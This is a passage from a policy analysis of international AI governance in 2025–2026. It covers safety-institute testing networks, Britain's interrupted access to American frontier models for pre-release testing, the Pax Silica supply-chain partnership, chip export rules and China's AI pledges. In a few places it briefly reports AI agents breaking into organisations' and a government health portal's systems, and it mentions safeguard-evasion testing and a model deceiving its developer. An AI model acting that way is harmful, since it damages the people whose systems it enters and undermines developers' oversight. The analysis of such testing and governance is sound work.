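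The Network began with more technical work. In early 2025, in an exercise led by Singapore's institute, members tested whether two open-weight models, which anyone can download, were equally safe in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Kiswahili, Telugu and Cantonese. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to defeat safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model both judged the answers.

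The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, so a government that tested a model only in English could overestimate how safe it was for speakers of other languages. The AI judge also did not always agree with the human reviewers. The testers concluded that future exercises needed translations suited to each culture and clearer instructions for reviewers.

*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a later exercise that covered AI agents. Britain, Singapore and Japan led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The aim was to develop better ways to test agents.

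These exercises required little sacrifice. The language tests used two models that anyone could download, so no government had to reveal an unreleased one. The United States joined the Network's first trial in November 2024, under Biden, but is not on the published participant lists for either 2025 exercise. Its change of government or the reorganisation of its institute might explain this.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and changed the group's name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and says Britain became the Network's coordinator. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes after Trump returned to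 office. The Canadian, Singaporean and South Korean institutes kept the word, and Australia included it in the name of its new institute. American politics is therefore a more plausible explanation for the Network's new name than any general change in how governments see AI, though no published record shows who proposed it.

The United States remained a member. In NIST's February 2026 notice, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, American officials presented the Network as a place to promote US interests. The Network's later guidance builds on a NIST document, which gave them some reason to be satisfied. This fits the structural prediction that a leading state will support rules based on its own practice. NIST also had an institutional interest in other governments adopting its methods.

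The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is the Network's first best-practice document, which members completed for a meeting in Seoul in July. It is for independent testers who use existing tests and let software, often another AI model, mark the answers. It tells them to decide exactly what they want to measure, check that a test isn't so easy that all the best models score alike, and compare the automatic marks with human judgements on a sample. It also tells them to try to bring out a model's full ability, changing the prompts if necessary, and to record each change.

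The document leaves out AI agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, and studies of how much a model would help someone commit a crime. It also leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do. Most of the dangers that worried governments in 2026 fall into these areas. Members may have found it easier to agree on less sensitive tests, but the document gives a more ordinary reason, which is that new testers are likely to start with automated tests. The AI Security Institute says the members will turn to agents next.

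### Why Kenya and Singapore, but not China or India?

Singapore owes its place to its technical capacity. Its institute led the language exercise and has since published *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide to testing the applications people use.

It accounts less well for the other three countries. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists China and India among the countries with institutes similar to Britain's, but does not mention Kenya. China and India set up their institutes only after the Network's first meeting, which might explain why they weren't founders. But Australia was a founding member a year before it announced an institute. Kenya could contribute in other ways, such as checking the Kiswahili prompts, but India could have done the same for Telugu.

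Alliance ties explain more of the Network's membership. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea all have defence treaties with the United States. Biden designated Kenya a major non-NATO ally in June 2024, five months before the Network met. Singapore has no such treaty but lets American ships and aircraft use its bases. China is the main American rival, and it is hard to imagine either Biden or Trump inviting it to join.

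India is a harder case for this explanation, because it cooperates with the United States on security but avoids formal alliances. It may have preferred to stay outside. No public record shows that India applied or was turned down. The members did not avoid India, since they planned to hold their next meeting at its AI summit in February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute.

Alliances also can't explain why France has its own seat while Germany and Italy, also in NATO, take part only through the EU. A domestic sponsor might explain the difference, because France has a national institute that writes for the Network, while a government without such an agency has nobody whose job depends on attending. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, announced the initial members in September 2024, four months after the Kenyan president's state visit to Washington. Her department may have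 included Kenya because the administration was already seeking closer ties with it, or because the department wanted an African member. The alliance and the sponsor would then be parts of the same explanation, and only records of the invitations could show which mattered more.

Fear of losing secrets is a weaker reason to exclude China from the Network than from tests of unreleased models, because the Network's guidance is public and China can download open-weight models too.

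### Britain's institute under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, founded what is now UK AISI in 2023. Labour's Keir Starmer kept it after winning the 2024 election, and so did his successor, Burnham. Burnham abolished the department that had run it but created the post of minister of state for AI and gave it to Kanishka Narayan, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*.

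The Star puts the British government's backing for the institute at £360 million, while its American counterpart, CAISI, will receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure seems to cover several years, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, though it is still large.

Britain's position helps explain why all three prime ministers supported UK AISI. Britain can't rival the United States or China in developing AI, but its skill in testing gives foreign governments and American firms a reason to deal with it. In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. According to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary,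 said the work had made many other countries want to learn from the institute.

But France, Canada and Japan are in a similar position, and none has built a body as large as UK AISI. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Sunak's interest in the dangers of advanced AI and his government's willingness to recruit specialists from outside the civil service explain its size better than Britain's position does. Once it existed, later governments would have lost influence by closing it.

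Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. In his *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, and that its staff were not looking into freedom of speech. In Paris that week, Vance had attacked European limits on speech.

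*The AI Security era has begun*, from the newsletter Transformer, treats the change mainly as an attempt to win favour with Trump. It also argues that the change was overdue, because combining work on catastrophic risks with work on bias had reduced Republican support for the former. The institute removed references to "unequal outcomes" from its website. But its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it would still study whether people could keep control of very capable AI, and ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* reports that the institute set up a new team with the Home Office to study criminal uses. Britain had changed how it presented the work more than the work itself. If the aim was to please Washington, Britain's dependence gave it the motive, but American domestic politics determined which changes would achieve that aim.

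Kyle also told The Times that month that he would make developers' voluntary testing agreements compulsory, and that he didn't expect Trump to object. The agreements were still voluntary in October 2026.

### Agreements between pairs of governments

Britain also tests and shares information through separate agreements with three allies.

| Partner | Date | What the governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
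| United States | April 2024 | Develop tests together, run at least one joint exercise and explore staff exchanges |
| Canada | May 2024, renewed 13 October 2026 | Share information on advanced models, work on common standards, explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests |
| Australia | 25 May 2026 | Share findings on what advanced models can do, research new risks and allow for staff exchanges |

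The institutes soon put Britain's agreement with the United States into practice. In an early account of its work, the AI Security Institute said that the two countries had begun joint testing and that it had tested several models before their release. But the agreement did not require American developers to give Britain access to any particular model, or require Washington to allow it.

The Canadian and Australian agreements can't replace access to American models, because neither partner has a comparable developer, but they let Britain pool expertise with governments that face the same problem. The Cabinet Office says Britain and Canada will use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports under their renewed partnership. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Its members already trust one another with secrets, which makes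 it easier to share information too dangerous to publish. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* cites rapid progress in AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks as a reason for the Australian agreement.

Britain and Canada announced their renewal a day after Narayan said Britain had secured access to the latest American models. Kendall had announced in April that Britain would work with middle powers, including Canada, France and Germany, and Australia signed in May, both before the United States restricted any British access. The interruption therefore can't have started these partnerships, though it may have made them more urgent as insurance against losing access again. Kendall also insisted that they should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

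### How Britain lost access and regained it

The first American restriction came on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone. Four days later, a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had tested both models before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

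Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats this reversal as part of a pattern in US policy on frontier AI. At the Seoul meeting in July, delegates from other institutes asked for earlier information from the US government before any similar action. Kim Myuhng-joo, head of South Korea's institute, described their unease in Yoo (2026), *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

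On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards, to approved American organisations but not to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. At about the same time, OpenAI let the institute test its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before release.

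British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington was behind Anthropic's decision, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of the same Financial Times report by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed American official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models.

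On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request after lobbying by Narayan. The next day Narayan announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a speech in which he said Britain had worked for several weeks "to retain access", in talks that ran from a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York.

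People willing to be named have confirmed only part of this account.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 | Henry de Zoete, its director, in a letter to a parliamentary committee |
| No organisation outside the United States had the model when it came out | UK AISI, reporting what Anthropic told it |
| The White House asked two developers to hold back new models | Two unnamed sources, one of them an American official, and an unnamed British official |
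| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Nobody on the record |
| Washington withdrew the request after British lobbying | The Telegraph, with partial support from Narayan |
| UK AISI is testing the latest American models | Narayan, who named one |

The British official's confirmation to Bloomberg, relayed by Business Standard, makes the request more credible because the official serves a different government. When Politico's report appeared, Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House and OpenAI did not immediately respond, so the exact terms remain unknown. Some later reports, such as LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, call it a ban. The earlier ones describe only a request, which the companies could in principle have refused at the risk of angering the president.

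Anthropic may have acted on the request, or limited the release for its own reasons. It announced that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. This suggests Washington had some say over foreign access. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), Kelly described the case Politico reported as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But the accounts of Politico's report name only Mythos 5.1, so Kelly may have counted the same case twice.

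It is also unclear how much access Britain lost. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that British ministers never confirmed losing access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. The only model Narayan named in October is Google's, and the reported request concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement doesn't show that UK AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

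### What the power gap can and can't explain

The United States was able to interrupt British testing because Britain depends on American companies for access to the most advanced models. Those companies have more to lose by offending their own president than by disappointing British officials, and Britain had no comparable model to withhold in return. It therefore lobbied, as one would expect of a weaker ally that feared abandonment.

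Structural theory also suggests a motive for the United States. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, even a close ally should expect less access as models become more powerful. The EU's cybersecurity agency didn't have Mythos 5.1 either, so Britain was not singled out.

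This explains a general tendency towards secrecy better than it explains the events of 2026. Britain received Mythos in April, when UK AISI showed that the model could already exploit security weaknesses. Britain also received GPT-6 Astra around the time it did not receive Mythos 5.1. The unnamed American official said that US policy had been to review every new frontier model first. If so, American officials may have cleared Astra quickly and taken longer over Mythos 5.1, and the apparent reversal in October may partly have been the end of that review. That would make the interruption less puzzling, but it conflicts with the Telegraph's report of a change in policy.

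The American official's stated reason fits the timing. In July and August, developers had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and a government worried about its own networks might well want to examine a new model first. But Australia's disclosure that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal can't have prompted the request, because it came on 23 September, a day before Politico's report and three weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to Britain. Even if the earlier incidents led to the request, they don't explain why the administration dropped it while such incidents continued.

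The reversal is therefore stronger evidence for a domestic explanation. The administration could have withdrawn the request because British ministers persuaded someone senior, or because officials disagreed about it from the start. The cyber director's office is responsible for protecting American networks, while CAISI benefits from British help with testing. Clayton's task force had begun to take charge of AI policy a week before the Telegraph's report. No source describes an argument between these offices, so the idea that officials disagreed remains a guess.

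British lobbying is better documented, because Narayan described it publicly and the talks took place before the announcement. But a minister has an interest in taking credit, and lobbying can succeed only if the other government is willing to change its mind. In Putnam's terms, granting access must already have been within the range that people in Washington would accept. Because the power gap was so large, the decision was Washington's, and it could have gone either way.

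Neoclassical realism can account for the reversal too, but it could have accounted for a permanent ban just as easily.

Britain can reduce its vulnerability only slightly. After the June restrictions, the University of Surrey published advice that countries should negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would help when a company is reluctant to provide access, but much less when the other government objects. Narayan seemed to accept this when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last. According to NDTV Profit, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

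McBride expects British access to get worse, and wrote in September that any British AI strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years is "unserious". His structural argument will look much weaker if American models keep getting stronger and Britain still receives them in late 2028. If access instead shrinks steadily no matter who holds office in Washington and London, the interruption of September 2026 will look like an early sign of that decline.

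## Why do states join Pax Silica and other AI partnerships?

About two dozen governments have joined Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on AI supply chains. Some members host parts of the supply chain that the United States can't do without, while others mainly want to buy American chips. They have joined although membership doesn't guarantee access to the best American models. Britain had been a member for almost nine months when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to British testers.

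### What members promise

The founding declaration of December 2025, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints in full, covers the AI industry from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Members say they will look for joint projects, coordinate how they enforce controls on sensitive technology, and cooperate in screening foreign investment. They also plan to act against the dumping of subsidised goods, which Western governments often accuse China of. In return, they will "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to all the technologies behind AI, though the declaration isn't binding and this wording commits Washington to very little.

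Members may gain more from separate deals with Washington. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, describes a hub-and-spoke design, in which the United States adds bilateral agreements suited to what each partner can supply. Writing after the second summit in June 2026, he found few tangible results, among them a training programme with Stanford University and plans for a pilot project to modernise ports and customs in Panama.

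The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 defines what members should protect. Sensitive technologies include any whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications and energy systems that support AI supply chains. These definitions give Washington a firmer basis for telling a partner that a Chinese-run port terminal, for example, is a shared problem. The State Department's accompanying note, also reprinted in Tulsa Today, proposes five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI use in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and AI security and resilience.

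### From seven members to about 25

The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended the founding summit but did not sign, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. Open Magazine's *India Backs AI Supply Chain Security Push* (2026) reported that the State Department listed the UAE, Qatar and Greece as signatories by February 2026. India signed on 20 February.

The largest expansion came at the June summit in Washington. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten. The new parties included Germany and the Netherlands, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), and the European Commission signed for the EU. In August, ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s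 Evolution* (2026) put the total at 25. Bean counts 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, so the two totals may differ only in whether they include Taiwan.

Only ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. All ten had joined Pax Silica by the end of February. The State Department called the meeting a founders' retreat and may not have invited the governments that joined later, so their absence is poor evidence that they refused to sign. A News, citing the Financial Times, reported that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. There seems to have been no announcement by early December that any of them had. The Commission signed the original declaration in June, not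 the San Francisco one.

### Two kinds of dependence

Most members depend on American technology for advanced AI and on China for processed minerals. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of roughly 70%. A government that could lose either supply has good reason to join a group that promises new sources of minerals and continued access to chips.

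Members had also seen how China could use its position. Two months before the founding summit, China announced export controls on rare earths that extended to some products made abroad. It suspended them after Trump and Xi met in Busan, but in November 2026 the Trump administration still complained that Beijing had not eased its restrictions enough, according to Jiji Press.

The United States needs partners too. The Standard points out that Japan supplies vital chipmaking equipment and materials, that South Korea dominates advanced memory and that Australia provides critical minerals. American export controls would also achieve less if Chinese buyers could turn to suppliers in Japan or South Korea.

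The founding signatories fit this structural explanation fairly well. Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all trade heavily with China and cooperate closely with the American armed forces. Britain and Israel are farther from China, but both rely on the United States for technology and security. However, the group is non-binding, so joining it is an easy way to please the United States.

### The chip rule of November 2026

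On the day members signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that controls chip exports, announced a rule that affects several of them. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries. It took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit.

Under the rule, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company from China or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100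 chip performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and roughly 750 H100s reach the limit. Linked data centres count together, so an operator that rents a Chinese company 400 H100s at each of two linked sites would exceed the limit.

The rule also covers chips that data centres have already installed. An operator needs permission if it later starts serving a Chinese customer above the limit. An operator that already serves such a customer has 90 days to get a licence, or it may face export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

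Three of the San Francisco signatories face new restrictions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore and the UAE, with exceptions for certain American-linked buyers in Singapore and some pre-approved entities in the UAE. Israeli chip designers can't qualify for the "authorized" status open to Japanese and Taiwanese ones, so their manufacturers need licences unless Washington has approved the designer individually. Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, has the same new requirement as Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, three of which belong to the rival organisation that China launched in July.

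Washington's rule seems to have sorted countries by the risk that computing power would reach China, and membership of Pax Silica made no visible difference. Structural theorists would expect a leading state to restrict supplies even to its friends if rivals were getting around its controls through them. But the rule casts doubt on whether partners reliably get access in return for their support. They may join because they fear having even less influence in Washington if they stay out.

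Domestic politics probably affected the rule's timing and authorship. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, but it says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Vanguard USA reports that the rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to one of the company's customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress. The scandal can't be the whole explanation, because National Law Review calls the rule "long-awaited".

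### India, the UAE and the East Asian chipmakers

India has avoided formal alliances since independence. Its governments now call this policy strategic autonomy, meaning the freedom to work with rival powers on different issues. India buys Russian oil and weapons and belongs to the BRICS group with China. It also depends on Chinese minerals and has a disputed border with China, where soldiers from both countries died in 2020.

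The balance of power explains why India might want to join Pax Silica better than it explains when India joined. India had the same reasons to join in December 2025, when it was absent from the founding summit, as it did when it signed two months later. In between, its relations with the United States had changed. The United States had imposed 50% tariffs on Indian goods in August 2025, partly because India was buying Russian oil, and the two governments announced a trade deal in February 2026.

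Strategic autonomy doesn't seem to have done much to keep India from joining. When the founders met without India, the opposition Congress party blamed Prime Minister Narendra Modi's poor relations with Trump rather than praising him for keeping his distance. The declaration also named no adversary and required no exclusive loyalty. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that popular Indian media presented Pax Silica as a semiconductor initiative, while the State Department always said it was more about AI. At the signing, Helberg stressed a shared "pro-innovation approach", according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026). That approach suited India's government, which wanted investment and had chosen not to regulate AI heavily.

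In the UAE, members of the ruling family help run both foreign policy and the companies that benefit from it. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs the AI company G42 and the investment firm MGX. Both companies joined the UAE delegation to the June summit, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). Bean says a proposed Pax Silica fund would include money from Mubadala, an Emirati state investor. In Putnam's terms, "ratification" is easy in such a country because the people who negotiate can also commit the money.

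This looks like a good example of domestic interests driving policy, but American pressure helped shape those interests. G42 needed American chips, so in 2023 and 2024 it phased out Chinese hardware and sold its stakes in Chinese companies to satisfy Washington. Wealthy monarchies also do not all make the same choice. Middle East AI News's *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) names only those three Gulf states, so Saudi Arabia apparently did not sign the June statement, even though it also has a huge state fund and wants American chips.

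Japan and South Korea are a better test because their positions are similar but their politics differ. Both are close to China, host American troops, and have chip companies that do a lot of business there. When they signed in December 2025, Japan's conservative prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, took a hard line on China, while South Korea's centre-left president, Lee Jae-myung, wanted to repair relations with Beijing. Both countries also signed in San Francisco. These matching decisions support the structural explanation, as does the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which calls economic cooperation an "indispensable part of our Alliance cooperation".

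The chip companies' interests are harder to use as evidence. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix sell memory for American AI systems but also run large factories in China, which need American permission to import some equipment. Both companies could lose business if Seoul angered either Washington or Beijing. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that companies took part in some sessions of the June summit, but no public record shows what the chipmakers wanted their governments to do.

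### Why did the Netherlands wait?

Japan and the Netherlands are both American allies that supply essential chipmaking machines and sell many of them to China. Japan signed at the first summit, but the Netherlands did not sign until six months later.

Distance may explain part of the delay, because China threatens Japan more directly than it threatens the Netherlands. The Dutch government also had reason not to provoke Beijing again. In the autumn of 2025 it took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and China blocked exports of the company's chips, which European carmakers needed. The Dutch government suspended its order less than a month before the Pax Silica summit.

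A domestic explanation fits the dates equally well. The Netherlands had a caretaker government in December 2025, and such governments usually leave new commitments to their successors. Rob Jetten's government took office in February 2026 and signed four months later.

By the time of the San Francisco meeting, the Netherlands no longer had a caretaker government, but it was quarrelling with Washington about ASML. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that the Dutch and French governments strongly oppose the MATCH Act, a US bill that would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing in China. Signing a declaration on protecting sensitive technology might have weakened the Dutch objection to the bill, but no public source connects the bill with the lack of a Dutch signature.

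Several European governments are also trying to depend less on the United States. In early December, Jetten and Macron hosted a technology summit in Paris, where the leaders of Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden signed a joint pledge to strengthen Europe's AI industry, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the meeting that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology in the past year. All four parties that Helberg had expected to sign Pax Silica in November took part. They may see no contradiction between joining Pax Silica and depending less on the United States, since the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented membership as a contribution to the EU's technological sovereignty.

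Canada attended the first Pax Silica summit as a guest but was still not a member after the second. Bean lists Canada's exclusion among the criticisms of Pax Silica, which suggests that Washington may not have wanted it to join. A state's absence from a partnership therefore doesn't prove that it chose to stay out.

### Hedging and brokerage

Some members kept working with China after they signed. Within days of the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance, The Standard reports, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation on AI in health care and manufacturing. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and China's organisation. This supports the structural prediction that states will join both sides' groups while membership requires little of them and is not exclusive.

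A broker has to help rivals agree on something, as well as keep its options open with both. *Brokerage in the Black Box*, the 2026 paper on "technological swing states", argues that India, Singapore and South Korea can do this partly because AI systems are so hard to explain. If nobody can fully trace how a model reached a decision, governments have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure. A middle power that designs these procedures well could make them acceptable to both sides. The paper describes three strategies: delaying and hedging, aligning selectively, and acting as an intermediary on norms.

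All three countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. Under the paper's categories, signing could count as selective alignment, but refusing could have counted as hedging, so the categories describe middle powers' options better than they predict which one a government will choose.

Singapore offers the best example of brokerage so far. In 2025 it brought together AI researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere, who agreed on priorities for safety research. Their agreement didn't commit their governments to anything, and Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen without an intermediary. A middle power would have a stronger claim to be a broker if the United States and China both adopted a testing method or reporting rule that it had drafted.

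### How much leverage do middle powers have?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that middle powers have little leverage over AI development. They host few of the companies that build the most advanced models, and would usually lose more than those companies if cooperation ended. Buying chips gives them only limited independence, because the November rule lets the US government set conditions on how they use chips they already own.

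One reply to Leicht is that ASML's machines, South Korean memory and Japanese materials are hard to replace, so the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could slow American AI development considerably if they acted together.

Such a threat is hard to make believable. IO+ reports that ASML earns only 1% of its revenue in Europe and sells its most advanced machines almost exclusively to the United States and East Asia. Withholding them would devastate the company, and the American components inside them give Washington some legal authority over where ASML can sell. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would also be threatening the country that helps defend them. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* adds that Europe lacks a cohesive semiconductor policy, which reduces its bargaining power.

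Even a believable threat to cut off machines would be a clumsy way to improve safety. A cutoff might slow everyone who needs new chips, but it wouldn't help a developer learn how to test a model. Skills that developers and governments want, such as Britain's in testing, may be more useful for improving safety.

Leicht's argument is therefore stronger for AI development than for supply chains, where a few middle powers can at least bargain. The MATCH Act will test how well they can bargain. If Congress passes it over Dutch objections and the Netherlands complies, even the country with the strongest chokepoint will have failed to protect its main company. If the Dutch win an exemption, they will have influenced American policy on chips, but not on the safety of AI models.

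### Do supply-chain partnerships bring safety commitments with them?

Pax Silica's two declarations include no call for members to test AI models, report incidents or limit dangerous abilities. At the June summit, 35 governments also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), which supports "pro-innovation regulation" and mentions "secure and trusted" AI but never safety. This matches the aim of moving the conversation about AI "from safety to opportunity", which Kratsios (2026) credited to Vice President Vance in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*.

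The proposed working group on security and resilience is the most likely place for a safety commitment to develop. Helberg said in June that Washington views danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). He added that Washington was carefully managing the release of its most advanced models so that they did not harm partners. A group with this focus could reasonably study AI agents that break into ports or power grids, but it would have less reason to study a model that deceives its developer and hasn't attacked anything.

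Pax Silica membership hasn't visibly drawn states into safety work so far. Six of the ten San Francisco signatories belong to the international testing network, but all six joined it before Pax Silica existed. The other four, India, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, have not joined. Membership also doesn't prevent states from supporting stricter rules. Singapore endorsed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September, less than two months before it signed in San Francisco.

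Some tools for controlling chips could eventually help enforce a safety agreement. Middle East AI News reports that the UAE has proposed a system for checking where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The November rule requires exporters to ask data centres who their customers are. Governments would need such information to enforce a limit on training dangerous models. At present, though, exporters have to ask about a customer's nationality, and the rule lets a company from a trusted country rent any number of chips without saying what it plans to build.

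## Why does China sign some pledges, and why did it agree on AI safeguards with the United States?

China belongs to neither Pax Silica nor the international testing network, but it has signed three of the five main civilian declarations on AI and reached several understandings with the United States. A change of government can't explain this pattern, just as it can't explain China's choices on military AI.

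### China's own programme

On 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China said that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It asked for a larger voice for developing countries and for talks within the UN on a new international institution. It opposed "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains, which referred to American chip controls without naming them. It also asked developers to keep AI under human control at all times.

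China then built support for this programme. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, supported by the United States, on helping poorer countries develop AI skills and infrastructure. That December, China and Zambia founded a Group of Friends at the UN to promote the same work. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched a year later.

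China's summit decisions mostly fit this programme. Britain invited it to Bletchley as a full participant, and the declaration required no change in Chinese policy. The next day, a smaller group of "like-minded" governments, which did not include China, agreed with companies on testing models before release. In Seoul, a small group of leaders met online without China and issued a declaration that promised to protect democratic values. China joined the ministers' meeting the next day but didn't sign their statement. In Paris it was again a full participant, and the declaration supported the UN and wider access to AI for poorer countries.

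China has not explained its decision in Seoul, so its dislike of exclusive groups is only the most likely reason. That dislike is a weaker explanation for why China did not sign the Call for Control of September 2026. The signatories wanted UN members to explore a new institution, as China had in 2023, and China already makes developers assess many models before release. China may have preferred its own organisation or objected to giving independent evaluators access to its companies' models, or the Nordic founders may never have asked it to sign.

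### Was China trying to slow the leader?

In September 2026, Trump told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading" (CBS News). A structural theorist would find this motive plausible, since a challenger gains time to catch up if the leader stops.

China's proposals give little support to the idea that it mainly wants to slow the United States. A government with that aim would have pressed for limits on training the largest models, but China has asked mostly for access to technology and an end to export controls. These would help China catch up without requiring either country to stop. They also appeal to the many governments that have few chips of their own, so they may bring China votes and status at the UN. Structural theory predicts that a challenger will seek such gains.

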